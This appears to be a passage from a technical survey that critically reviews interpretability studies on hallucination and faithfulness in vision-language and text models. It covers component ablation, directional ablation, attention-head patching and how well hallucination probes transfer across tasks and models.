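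Ablation results are easy to misread. A model may hold the same information in two places, so removing one copy changes nothing even if the model normally uses it. Removing a direction can also change answers just by damaging the model, so a good experiment compares the effect with that of removing a random direction.

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Like steering, it tests sufficiency, but it has the advantage of using values the model itself produced.

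### Turning down whole components

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the most direct tests of a fixed direction. It studies five open models on POPE's hardest questions, where the absent objects are ones that often appear with those in the picture.

They began by looking for the components that matter, where a component is either the attention part or the MLP of one layer. They ran the model on each question in three ways:

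1. normally
2. with enough noise on the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance
3. with the same noise, but with one component restored to its value from the normal run

The "score gap" is the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's logit. A component's effect is the change in this gap when it is restored:

effect = score gap with the component restored − score gap with noise alone

The researchers compared each component's effect on correct answers with its effect on hallucinated ones across 1,000 questions per model. They call the components with a clearly larger effect on correct answers the grounding pathway (11 to 29 components per model) and those with a clearly larger effect on hallucinated answers the hallucination pathway (6 to 30).

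They then multiplied the outputs of the hallucination components by 0.25 or 0.5, using 100 separate questions to choose the factor. In LLaVA, scaling down all 30 components lowered accuracy by 9 points, so they scaled down only the 10 strongest.

| Model | Absent objects accepted (%) | Accuracy (%) | Present objects recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4 → 4.0 | 88.2 → 87.2 | 85 → 78 |
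| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 5.0 → 3.0 | 88.5 → 88.5 | 82 → 80 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4 → 4.4 | 84.8 → 84.6 | 88 → 74 |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6 → 5.6 | 88.4 → 86.4 | 92 → 78 |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5 → 9.0 | 88.0 → 87.8 | 92 → 85 |

The paper's main result is that hallucination fell by 40–76% while accuracy dropped by at most 2 points. The last column is derived from the other two and does not appear in the paper. Half of POPE's questions are about present objects, so a model that accepts fewer absent objects at the same accuracy must also miss more present ones. Llama rejected 14 more of every 100 absent objects and missed 14 more of every 100 present ones.

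The intervention mostly made the models say "no" more often. By the signal detection measure, the ability to tell present objects from absent ones rose slightly in three models and fell slightly in two. Turning down randomly chosen components instead raised the hallucination rate in all three models tested, so the choice of components matters, but the targeted ones may be components that favour "yes".

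The error counts are also small. LLaVA's 40% reduction is a drop from about ten errors to six. The paper describes a test set of 400 questions, separate from the 100 used for tuning. But some of its figures, such as an accuracy of 84.6%, are impossible with 400 questions and possible with all 500, so the test for some models may have included the tuning questions.

The same settings reduced some other kinds of error on AMBER. Relation errors fell by 36–47% in three models, by 6% in LLaVA, and not at all in InternVL3-14B. Attribute errors fell by 23% in Llama and 17% in InternVL3-8B, and hardly changed in the rest. The correct answer to every AMBER question in this test was "no", so a tendency to say "no" would lower the error rate by itself. But a uniform tendency should have reduced attribute errors too, and in Qwen3-VL they barely changed while relation errors fell by 16.5 points. This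 suggests that the intervention was at least somewhat selective.

### The comparison with a fixed direction

Liu, Zhong and colleagues also tested whether intervening on directions could reduce hallucination. In one method, they took the difference between each hallucination component's average activation on hallucinated and on correct answers, and removed that direction from the component. In the other, they trained a probe on every attention head to tell hallucinated from correct answers, then shifted the activations of the 12 to 96 heads with the best probes along those probes' directions. The table gives the change in the hallucination rate, in percentage points.

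| Model | Random components turned down | Mean difference removed | Probe directions | Hallucination components turned down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +1.1 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −4.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | not tested | not tested | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | +7.2 | +1.0 | −7.0 | −14.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | +0.7 | +1.5 | −11.0 | −10.0 |
| InternVL3-14B | not tested | not tested | −0.5 | −6.5 |

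Removing the mean difference did not reduce hallucination in any of the three models tested. The probe directions reduced it in all five models they were tested on, but turning down components reduced it more in every model except InternVL3-8B. The paper concludes that hallucination acts through several directions and that no fixed direction captures it.

The experiment doesn't establish this reading, though it is a reasonable one. Turning a component down shrinks its whole output, including the part that is the same on every question. Suppose a component outputs (4, 1) on hallucinated answers and (4, 0) on correct ones, and that the first entry always makes "yes" more likely. The difference is (0, 1), so removing that direction leaves the 4 unchanged. Halving the output cuts the 4 to 2, which makes "yes" less likely on every question. Turning the component down would therefore work better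 than removing the direction, even though the two groups differ along only one dimension.

The probe directions also seem to represent "yes" to a large extent. When InternVL3-8B was pushed hard towards hallucination, it answered "yes" for 37 of 50 absent objects and 49 of 50 present ones. When it was pushed equally hard the other way, it did so for 3 absent objects and 39 present ones. Every hallucinated answer on this test is a "yes", so a probe could learn to detect "yes" answers instead of hallucinations.

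Neither method tested one direction for the whole model. Each component or head had its own direction, and the experiment did not remove a shared direction from the residual stream, which all the components and heads add to.

### How much the variance argument proves

The paper also makes a geometric argument against a single direction. For each hallucination component, Liu, Zhong and colleagues subtracted the average activation on correct answers from the activations on hallucinated ones, then measured how much of the remaining variance lay along its leading direction. The averages for the five models ranged from 45% to 69%. They argue that this limits what any single direction can do, because the rest of the signal lies along other directions.

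The trouble is that these activations also vary with what is in the picture. Suppose that hallucination always shifts an activation by 2 along one direction, and that differences between pictures add a variance of 1 along each of four others. The leading direction's share is then

4 / (4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 50%

This falls within the reported range, even though hallucination has only one dimension in the example. The paper also reports an effective number of dimensions between 2.4 and 6.8, and the example's would be 3.2.

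The researchers declined to interpret the same measurement for grounding components because variation between pictures affects it. That objection applies equally to the hallucination components. A useful control would be to repeat the measurement on correct answers and check whether their variance is less spread out.

A direction's share of the variance also doesn't determine its effect on the answer. Later layers can be very sensitive to a small difference along one direction and unaffected by large differences along others.

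### A polarity flip that mostly follows from the definition

On correct answers, restoring a grounding component raised the correct answer's score on average in all five models, but on hallucinated answers it lowered that score. In Qwen3-VL, the average effects were +1.59 and −1.08, respectively. Liu, Zhong and colleagues call this a polarity flip and suggest that grounding components come to carry the model's non-visual output during hallucination.

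We should expect this change of sign from any component that helps carry the model's answer. Restoring such a component moves the noisy run towards the answer the model gave in the normal run, so the effect counts as positive if that answer was right and negative if it was wrong. Suppose that noise reduces the score gap to 0 and that restoring a component recovers a quarter of the normal gap. Its effect is then +1 when the normal gap is +4 and −0.5 when the normal gap is −2, even though the component does the same thing in both cases.

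The researchers' selection of components adds to the contrast, since they chose those with a larger effect on correct answers for the grounding pathway. They measured the flip on a fresh sample of questions, so it is not just a chance result from the first sample. A better measure would score each component by how far it moves the noisy run towards the model's own normal answer, right or wrong. Any difference between the two groups that remained under this measure would be worth explaining.

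Restoring information from the picture made the hallucinated answer more likely. It should have made no difference if the model said "yes" purely out of habit, so something in the picture probably encouraged the answer, such as a table laid for dinner when the question is about a fork. If so, the model misused visual evidence, and a direction that only made it rely more on the image might not correct the hallucination.

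The name "hallucination pathway" is also questionable, because in four of the five models, restoring one of its components on hallucinated answers moved the score slightly towards the correct answer on average.

The study's clearest result may be the redundancy among a pathway's components. Restoring a whole pathway at once had, on average, only about a third of the summed effect of restoring its components separately. Halving the grounding components' outputs hardly changed the InternVL3 models' accuracy, while setting those outputs to zero reduced every model to chance. A weak or partial ablation can therefore miss something that the model depends on.

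### Removing a direction for obvious or subtle errors

Removing a direction from the residual stream itself has worked better. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked whether mistakes that people notice easily have a different direction from those they miss.

Forty volunteers viewed pictures with short descriptions and had 15 seconds to find any wrong word. An error counted as obvious if at least four of five people found it, and as elusive if at most two did, or if three did with a median response time over 12 seconds. For one picture, everyone spotted that "cloudless" was wrong, but only one person in five noticed that a boat wasn't wooden. The final set had 351 obvious errors, 219 elusive ones and 689 accurate descriptions.

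Three models then judged whether each description matched its picture, answering "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". For each kind of error, the researchers subtracted the average activation on accurate descriptions from the average on wrong ones to get a direction. They used validation examples to choose the best layer and position, then removed most of the activation's component along that direction throughout the network. The table gives the change in the probability of a wrong answer, in percentage points.

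| Model | Direction removed | On obvious errors | On elusive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Obvious | −32.1 | −25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Elusive | −19.6 | −16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Obvious | −8.1 | −4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Elusive | −17.4 | −15.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Obvious | −35.3 | −26.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Elusive | −17.5 | −19.4 |

In every model, one of the two directions worked better than the other on both obvious and elusive errors. The paper's conclusion that each direction works best on its own kind of error is therefore true only in a relative sense. When the test moved from obvious to elusive errors, the elusive direction lost less of its effect than the other direction, or gained some.

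In a more informative experiment, Pang and colleagues mixed the two directions in varying proportions in two models. Both kinds of error were lowest at an intermediate mix. If each kind of error had its own direction, removing the matching one should have worked best. The two may instead be rough estimates of one shared direction, in which case averaging them would cancel some of the noise. The cosine similarity between them also rose in deeper layers, where the researchers found the directions they used.

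The results for LLaVA-OneVision are some of the best evidence in this literature for a single direction. Removing the obvious direction raised the probability of a correct answer by 32.8 points on obvious errors and 24.8 on elusive ones. It also raised this probability by 1.4 points on accurate descriptions, whereas a simple bias towards "No" would have lowered it. Accuracy on two general benchmarks barely changed.

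The result was weaker for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Its wrong answers on obvious errors fell by 32 points, but 26 of those points shifted to "Uncertain" and only 6 to the correct answer.

These results all come from models judging a supplied description that contains one wrong word. The direction might represent a tendency to accept false statements, which may not be what makes a model invent things in its own captions. The study also did not compare its directions with random ones.

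### Removing several directions from the weights

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Nullu*, tested removal on captions. They gave each model pairs of captions for the same image, one accurate and one with invented objects, averaged the activations over the words, and subtracted. Stacking these differences for many images gives a matrix, and a standard decomposition finds the k directions that account for most of it. With those directions as the columns of V, the method edits the MLP weights W in the second half of the language model:

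W becomes (I − VVᵀ)W

When k is 1, the edit is directional ablation built into the weights, so it adds no computation when the model runs. It changes only the MLPs, so attention heads can still carry information along those directions.

Removing 4 directions from LLaVA-1.5 reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 20.4% to 15.2%. Removing 8 from MiniGPT-4 reduced it from 32.4% to 21.4%, and removing 32 from mPLUG-Owl2 reduced it from 22.9% to 15.6%. The captions were short (at most 64 tokens), so these rates are lower than in most captioning studies.

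The number of directions mattered in an odd way in LLaVA-1.5:

| Directions removed per layer | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with an invented object (%) | 20.2 | 15.2 | 17.8 | 17.2 |

Removing the two leading directions had almost no effect. This is evidence against the direction of largest difference between accurate and altered captions also being the one that causes hallucination. It is weaker evidence against a single direction causing hallucination, because the direction responsible could rank third or fourth. The unedited model's hallucination rate varied by 2.8 points between repeated runs, so the differences between removing 4, 8 and 16 directions may be noise.

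To find out what the directions represent, Yang and colleagues converted them into words. The most common included "background", "left", "right", "nearby" and "another". Because the model is also more likely to use such words when the picture is distorted, they conclude that the directions reflect the language model's biases. Captions also use these words to introduce minor objects at the edge of a scene, where models tend to invent objects. Suppressing the words could therefore make the model end its caption before it reaches that part of the scene. However, LLaVA-1.5's captions mentioned nearly as many real objects as before, with recall falling only from 64.1% to 63.6% on one version of the test.

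On POPE, the largest gains again came partly from reducing a bias toward answering "yes". The unedited MiniGPT-4 answered "yes" to nearly every question. Editing raised its accuracy on the hardest questions from 55.2% to 66.7%, but lowered its recognition of present objects from 97.1% to 78.5%.

The paper also tests whether the removed directions represent hallucination by comparing activations before and after the edit for 100 captions that the edit corrected. The differences aligned with the removed directions about ten times as strongly as random vectors did. But this result is almost guaranteed, because the edit works by changing activations along those directions. Removing four random directions and counting the invented objects would have been a better test.

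### Attention heads that bring in memory

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) ablated attention heads instead of directions. It tested five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters on pictures of recoloured objects from Visual CounterFact, using two questions, "What color is this strawberry here?" and "What color is a strawberry usually?" For each model, it kept only the pictures for which the model answered both questions correctly, which left between 73 and 212 of the 467.

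For each picture, they copied one head's output at the last position from the run with one question into the run with the other. They scored the result by how much of the difference between the two runs it restored:

restoration = (patched gap − original gap) / (other run's gap − original gap)

Here the gap is the usual colour's logit minus the pictured colour's. A score of 1 means that one head alone reproduces the other run's preference, and 0 means that it has no effect. Only 2.5–4.8% of heads stood out, mostly in the second half of the network. Most of these, between 8 and 24 per model, moved the answer towards the copied run, and a few moved it away.

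The researchers then set the main group's outputs to zero. This changed 68–96% of answers to the "usually" question from the usual colour to the pictured one, but only 0.8–7.5% of answers to the "here" question. They conclude that models answer from the image by default and need a small set of heads to answer from memory.

That conclusion depends on how the researchers searched for heads. In a second search, they kept the question the same and changed the picture. This search found a partly different set of heads, and removing them changed up to 40.6% of the image-based answers. In three of the five models, the new heads mattered more for answers from the image than for answers from memory. So removing heads tends to disrupt the kind of answer used to find them, although the original asymmetry remained in both PaliGemma models.

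The study gives some support to the idea of a direction that selects a source, like the learned one in *Seeing or Knowing?*, because choosing the source seems partly separate from producing the word. Some of the late heads produce the answer itself, since converting their outputs into words puts the pictured colour among the top 20 in over 80% of cases. Most earlier heads do not, but they still affect which answer the model gives.

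But the heads affected the choice differently across models. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, they shifted attention away from the image when the question was about memory. In PaliGemma, they attended to the image about equally in both cases but extracted different information from it. The effect was also more spread out in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where 85.5% of the changes needed more than one head, than in PaliGemma-3B, where a single head accounted for 60% of the group's effect.

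Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, searched for similar heads in LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma 3. They showed the models strange scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and asked them to complete "The wolf is howling at the". They converted each head's output into words and ranked the heads by how strongly they favoured "sun", which matches the image, or "moon", which matches the model's memory. In LLaVA-NeXT, the 20 heads that most favoured the image gave it about 60% of their attention, compared with under 30% for the 20 that most favoured memory. Reducing the first group's attention to the image, or raising the second group's attention to the text, shifted the models' answers between image and memory.

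This ranking finds heads that write an answer directly, so it would miss most of the earlier heads that Lietzow and colleagues found, which influence the choice without writing a colour. A search limited to heads or directions that resemble the answer could miss the mechanism that selects it.

### Heads that copy the prompt

A model can also follow a false statement in the prompt. Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, asked models to "Describe the four waterlilies" in a picture of three, after checking that the models could count them. They ablated heads one at a time, replacing each head's output with an average, and selected the 3 to 10 heads per model whose ablation did most to restore the true count.

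| Model | Repeats the false count (%) | Gives the true count (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6 → 1.4 | 45.7 → 77.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5 → 3.2 | 37.7 → 70.7 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1 → 10.2 | 30.5 → 70.9 |

Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers lowered the first figure by only 2 to 6 points. The models still counted about as well as before when asked directly, and still repeated a sentence from the prompt when asked to. This ablation is more convincing than most because it has a random control and because true counts rose by 62–78% as much as false ones fell.

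Ablating the same heads also reduced errors when the prompt named a false colour, such as "Describe the purple banana". Errors fell from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. These figures slightly overstate the improvement, since 10–16% of the answers after ablation avoided the error by not mentioning a colour.

Many of the heads are in the first layer. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision share a language model and have the same two most important heads, which suggests that the copying comes from the language model and not from the training on images.

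The heads that Lietzow and colleagues found for memory are mostly in the second half of the network, while the main heads for copying the prompt are near the start. This difference counts against a single mechanism controlling faithfulness. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ and because Lietzow and colleagues intervened only at the last position, so they could have missed early heads that act on the words of the question. Even so, a late direction for choosing between image and memory may have little effect on a false number that entered the computation in the first layer.

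### Why copying the last position gives different results

Lietzow and colleagues copied a single head's output at the last position from the "here" run into the "usually" run. For the strongest heads, this changed 27–74% of answers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied the entire activation at that position and changed 0–1% of answers, but copying the activations at every position at once had a large effect.

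Much of the disagreement comes from what differed between the two runs in each experiment. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues kept the question and changed the picture. After patching, the last position held the activation for an ordinary banana, but the image positions still held activations for a blue one, so later attention heads could copy "blue" to the last position again. Lietzow and colleagues used the same picture with different questions, so the image positions held the same evidence in both runs, and the last position differed mainly in which source the question required.

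This can't be the whole explanation, because when Lietzow and colleagues swapped the picture too, copying the last position still restored the other run's preference, mostly within a window of layers that began 52–76% of the way through the network. The layer where the copy is made must also matter. At the final layer, the model computes its answer from the last position alone, so copying that position there has to work under either design. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied at about the layer where the pictured colour overtook the usual one, which may have been too early.

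The direction of the change also matters. The table shows the first layer at which copying the last position changed half of the answers when the two runs had different questions.

| Model | Layers in model | Towards the pictured colour | Towards the usual colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 36 | 24 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 18 | 21 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 32 | 12 | 31 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 26 | 13 | 25 |
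| PaliGemma-10B | 42 | 31 | 40 |

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues were pushing answers towards the usual colour, which takes more layers in all five models. In LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma-3B, it took until the end of the network even with the more favourable design. The last position had not yet received all the necessary image information at the depth they tested, so their 0–1% result does not mean that this position is irrelevant.

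### When an encoded direction does not reach the answer

The effect of a direction can also depend on the prompt. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, asked ten models which quarter of a picture contained an object, with four lettered options. At each layer, they averaged the activations at the object's name for each of the four locations. They then added five times the difference between two of these averages to the activations at the same word, to see whether the model switched its answer from one location to the other.

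They measured how often the intervention switched the model's preferred option to the target, then subtracted the rate for a random direction of the same length. The difference was close to zero up to about layer 8 in every model, even though earlier work had found the locations encoded in early layers. It then rose, reaching 16 percentage points at layer 16 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 33 at layer 12 in Janus-Pro. A direction can thus be present for many layers before changing it affects the answer.

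These results came from a prompt that asked for only a letter. When the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", the effect nearly disappeared in eight of the ten models. It was present in all ten when the prompt instead asked the model to describe where it saw the object. Both prompts lead the model to write reasoning first, so the extra text alone does not explain the difference.

"Vanished" needs qualification because the measure counts only changes in the preferred option, at the point where the model is about to start its reasoning. In InternVL3-8B, the intervention raised the target option's logit by 0.42 without making it the preferred option. When Wang and Xu let three models reason and then repeated the test just before the answer letter, the target's logit rose in all three. The step-by-step prompt seems to delay or weaken the direction's influence more than it blocks it.

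These directions represent location, not faithfulness, but the same problem could affect a test of a faithfulness direction. An ablation that does nothing at one layer and with one prompt might work at another layer or with different wording. An intervention can also work on one measure and fail on another. In Janus-Pro, with the prompt that asked for a description, the intervention changed the preferred option by 40 percentage points more than a random direction did, but steering did not change the model's accuracy when it wrote out full answers.

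## Tests on new tasks, datasets and models

A direction that represents faithfulness in general should work on data that was not used to find it. If researchers find it with questions about objects, it should also detect wrong colours and invented details in captions. To test this, they fit a direction on task A, freeze it and score it on task B. They also need to fit a direction on B for comparison, because a low score may only mean that B is hard.

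Suppose the frozen direction has an AUROC of 0.65 on B. AUROC, called AUC earlier, is the probability that the direction ranks a random grounded answer above a random ungrounded one, so chance is 0.50. If a direction fitted on B reaches 0.66, the frozen direction transfers almost perfectly. If the fitted direction reaches 0.90, the frozen one achieves only 0.15 of a possible 0.40 above chance.

### Why the measures disagree

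Accuracy depends on a threshold as well as a direction. Suppose projections on A are around 4 for grounded answers and around 2 for ungrounded ones, so the threshold is set at 3. If every projection on B is 3 higher, all the answers fall above that threshold and are classified as grounded. Accuracy on a balanced test drops to 50%, while the AUROC stays the same.

The cosine similarity of two directions doesn't depend on the data, so it can understate or overstate how similarly they rank answers. If the direction fitted on B is (1, 0) and the one from A is (0.1, 0.995), their cosine is 0.1, but they rank the answers in B identically if activations on B never vary along the second axis. If the direction from A is instead (0.995, 0.1), the cosine is 0.995. But if the two groups of answers in B differ by 1 along the first axis, and the subject of the question spreads activations along the second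 with a standard deviation of 100, the direction from A separates the groups with an AUROC of only about 0.53.

Noise also lowers the cosine. If two estimates of the same direction each contain an error as long as the direction itself, their expected cosine is about 0.5. Two random vectors with 3,584 entries typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. So a cosine of 0.3 is compatible with both a shared component and a real difference. A good reference point is the cosine between two directions fitted to separate samples of the same task.

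### What text-only models suggest

The closest text-only equivalent of an unfaithful answer about an image is a summary that adds something its source does not support. To detect such summaries, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, gave a language model an article followed by a summary and trained a linear probe on the activation at the final full stop. The probe's F1 was 0.99 on one set of news summaries and 0.97 on another. A probe trained on either set lost little accuracy on the other, whereas a word-overlap detector fell from 0.78 to 0.42.

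This does show transfer, but only between sets with similar errors, because a GPT-4.1 model created the errors in both by inserting a made-up detail. The researchers also tested stories that contradict themselves, such as one in which a bald man goes for a haircut. F1 was 0.75 with one model and 0.84 with a larger one, but the probes were trained on the stories, so these scores are not evidence of transfer.

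The direction may partly separate new content from repeated content. In a million samples of ordinary text, the lowest-scoring passages were very repetitive. Steering a model strongly along the direction produced hallucinations in 86% of its summaries. Steering it strongly against the direction produced them in 35%, but also made 84% of the summaries repetitive. A made-up detail never appears in the article, so a direction that detects new content would do well on the news datasets.

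*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) tested probes on three tasks: summarising news, continuing a conversation using a supplied fact, and describing restaurants from a list of attributes. The probes worked well on the task they were trained on and poorly on the others. The researchers could not tell whether the probes had learned quirks of each task or whether no common signal exists.

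They also compared the model's natural errors with errors created by editing a text or its source so that the two no longer matched. The table gives F1, with the training errors named first.

| Task | Natural → natural | Edited → natural | Guessing, natural errors | Natural → edited | Edited → edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Conversation | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
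| Restaurants | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The F1 of 0.71 on restaurants is no better than tuned guessing, because errors are so common there. Transfer in the other direction was much better, at 0.94. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it could not reveal this difference. These probes combine many layers and positions, so they are not single directions. The result matters for VLMs because several of the hallucination vectors described earlier came from captions that a GPT model had altered.

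### One probe for seven tasks

Other text-only studies label answers as correct or incorrect, which is further from faithfulness because a correct answer can come from memory. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred among the datasets that test factual recall, but mostly failed to transfer between those datasets and the ones on biology or mathematics.

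The cosines between the probes were mostly below 0.5, but above 0.7 for two trivia datasets. Pairs with higher cosines transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59. The paper attributes the failures to this geometry, but the correlation implies that the cosines account for only about a third of the variation in transfer.

The researchers then trained probes that use as few of the activation's entries as possible. Most pairs of these probes shared less than 15% of their entries. This small overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because when several entries carry the same information, which of them a probe uses is almost arbitrary.

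Training on more tasks did not solve the problem. A probe trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The best weighted combination of the six other directions also did worse than that probe.

However, one probe trained on all seven datasets did almost as well as seven separate probes, and so did the sum of those seven. The paper takes this as further evidence that the directions are orthogonal, arguing that overlapping directions would interfere when added. But directions that point the same way would not interfere, so the result is also consistent with a shared direction.

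It also shows how a single direction can separate right answers from wrong ones on every task without representing any one feature. The direction can be the sum of seven features at right angles to each other, as long as each task relies on one of them and varies little along the other six. A VLM probe trained and tested on the same mixture of errors could succeed in this way, so the test has to include a kind of error that the probe wasn't trained on.

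### A direction that helps on some tasks and hurts on others

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed the average difference between activations after correct and incorrect answers to 50 science questions from the ARC test. They then used this difference as a direction for choosing between candidate answers on other tests. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. The second figure, where there is one, is for a direction fitted on the test task.

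| Test task | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +20.4 / 0.0 | +19.7 / +7.7 | +5.0 |
| Chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| World history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| Completing everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | −11.0 / +6.3 | −16.7 / −4.7 | −26.7 / −16.4 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +4.8 / +41.5 | +12.9 / +38.1 | +8.6 / +44.9 |

The direction helped on most of the factual tests and hurt on HellaSwag. But in Gemma and Llama, even a direction fitted on HellaSwag did worse than the baseline, so poor transfer was only part of the problem. TruthfulQA is the clearest failure to transfer, since the frozen direction achieved 12% to 34% of the gain from a refitted one.

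The researchers explain this pattern by the low cosines between the directions, but their biology results don't fit that explanation. In Qwen, the science and biology directions had a cosine below 0.16, yet the science direction added 20.4 points on biology and the biology direction added nothing. The researchers attribute this to the small, noisy set of biology examples, which would also lower the cosine. A refitted direction is a fair standard only if there are enough examples to fit it well.

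The format of the answer also mattered. When a model wrote its own answers to trivia questions, using the science direction to choose among five of them lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, while a perfect choice would have raised it by 10.7. These figures come from an earlier version of the paper and may not be final, since a later version has the much more cautious title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

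Correctness probes may partly detect how hard the question is. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes for correctness were at most about 3 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline built from features of the prompt. The paper argues that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, and that a model doesn't need to represent this relation. Faithfulness to an image differs a little because the model has both the answer and the image, so it could compare them, though it may not.

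A probe may also detect only some errors. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) report in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that one kind of hallucination produces hidden states much like those of factual answers, while another forms a cluster that is easy to detect.

### From yes-or-no questions to captions

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct multimodal test in *VIB-Probe*. They trained detectors on POPE's questions about common but absent objects, then tested them without retraining on other yes-or-no questions and on written descriptions. For each POPE question, they gave the model a right and a wrong answer and recorded its activations for both. The detectors therefore learned to recognise answers that conflict with the image rather than the model's own mistakes.

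A simple probe on the last layer lost 32.4% of its performance on M-HalDetect, a set of detailed descriptions with errors marked by experts. VIB-Probe lost less, according to the paper. For comparison, the table shows the average precision, in percent, of detectors trained on each test for LLaVA-1.5. Average precision is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall.

| Detector trained and tested on | POPE | AMBER | M-HalDetect | COCO captions |
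|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 94.5 | 76.8 | 69.8 | 62.6 |
| VIB-Probe | 97.0 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 66.5 |

Even when trained on M-HalDetect data, the simple probe scores 25 points lower on M-HalDetect than on POPE. Random guessing also scores lower there, about 25% rather than 50%, because only a quarter of the segments contain errors. If the 32.4% decline was measured from the POPE score, most of it would have occurred even with perfect transfer.

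VIB-Probe's better transfer is weak evidence about any single direction. The method takes the outputs of all 1,024 attention heads in LLaVA-1.5, passes them through a nonlinear network, and compresses the result to 256 numbers. The final step is linear, but in a space that the network has learned. Such a network can combine separate signals, for example by flagging an error if an activation lies far along a direction for absent objects or far along another for wrong colours, so it could detect both kinds of error even if no single direction in the model did.

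Restricting the detector's input to the second half of the layers reduced its average precision on M-HalDetect from 82.4% to 65.9%. Earlier layers therefore seem to provide information that this detector cannot get from later ones. This suggests that a direction at one layer is incomplete for detection, though it could still be the one the model uses.

### Detecting wrong words in six models

In *HalluWord*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected the uncorrected answers of six VLMs to 1,500 questions about images and labelled every word that expressed an error. The questions fall into ten categories, including existence, colour, counting and spatial relations. The results also show how much a detector's apparent performance depends on the measure. The table compares two kinds of single direction, each fitted separately for five models, with a detector that flags no words. Scores for the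 directions are averaged across the models. The figures in the last column follow from the share of erroneous words, which averages 9.3%.

| Measure (%) | Linear probe | Mean difference | Flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 92.2 | 82.4 | 50.0 |
| Average precision | 55.6 | 26.4 | 9.3 |
| F1 | 56.0 | 34.1 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 91.2 | 68.4 | 90.7 |
| Recall | 62.5 | 87.1 | 0 |

The linear probe's 91.2% accuracy is barely better than that of a detector that never flags an error. Its AUROC is more impressive, and nonlinear probes hardly improved on it (92.2% for a recurrent network). So within each model, one linear direction captures most of what these detectors can find across a broad mixture of questions. The mean difference, the usual choice for steering, is much worse at detecting errors.

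Some of this performance probably comes from distinguishing kinds of words. Annotators marked "three" in "There are three chairs" but not the words around it, so numbers and colours are far more likely to be marked as errors than "the" or "are". A probe that only recognised such words would have a good AUROC. A text-only baseline would show how much of the performance comes from this.

Shi and colleagues then applied a detector trained on LLaVA-1.5 to the other models. For each target model, they also ran its answers through LLaVA and used the paired activations to learn a linear map from the target's activations to LLaVA's. They did not need labels for the target's errors to learn the map. The table compares the frozen LLaVA detector with a detector of the same kind trained on each target.

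| Target model | F1, own detector | F1, LLaVA's detector | AUROC, own detector | AUROC, LLaVA's detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.2 | 53.0 | 90.4 | 90.7 |
| InternVL2-4B | 58.0 | 55.6 | 93.6 | 93.0 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 54.1 | 42.1 | 91.0 | 89.9 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 53.1 | 47.2 | 92.9 | 92.1 |

In GLM, AUROC fell by only 1 point but F1 fell by 12. The threshold is probably one reason, because it came from LLaVA, where 16% of words are errors, compared with 6% in GLM. But average precision, which doesn't use a threshold, also fell, from 46.2% to 36.0%, so the threshold isn't the only reason.

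The map is essential, since an alternative method that aligns the main axes of the two models' activations gave an AUROC of 51.6% in GLM, about chance. However, the map learns to predict how LLaVA would represent the same answer and image, so the detector may be classifying another model's text by how LLaVA would represent it. This could work even if the target model had no faithfulness direction of its own. The test also does not transfer a single direction, because the detector is a recurrent network that takes 256 dimensions as input.

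A separate 27-billion-parameter VLM, trained to check answers against the image, scored well above any of the probes without using the answering model's activations. Its average detection F1 on the five models was 70.1%.

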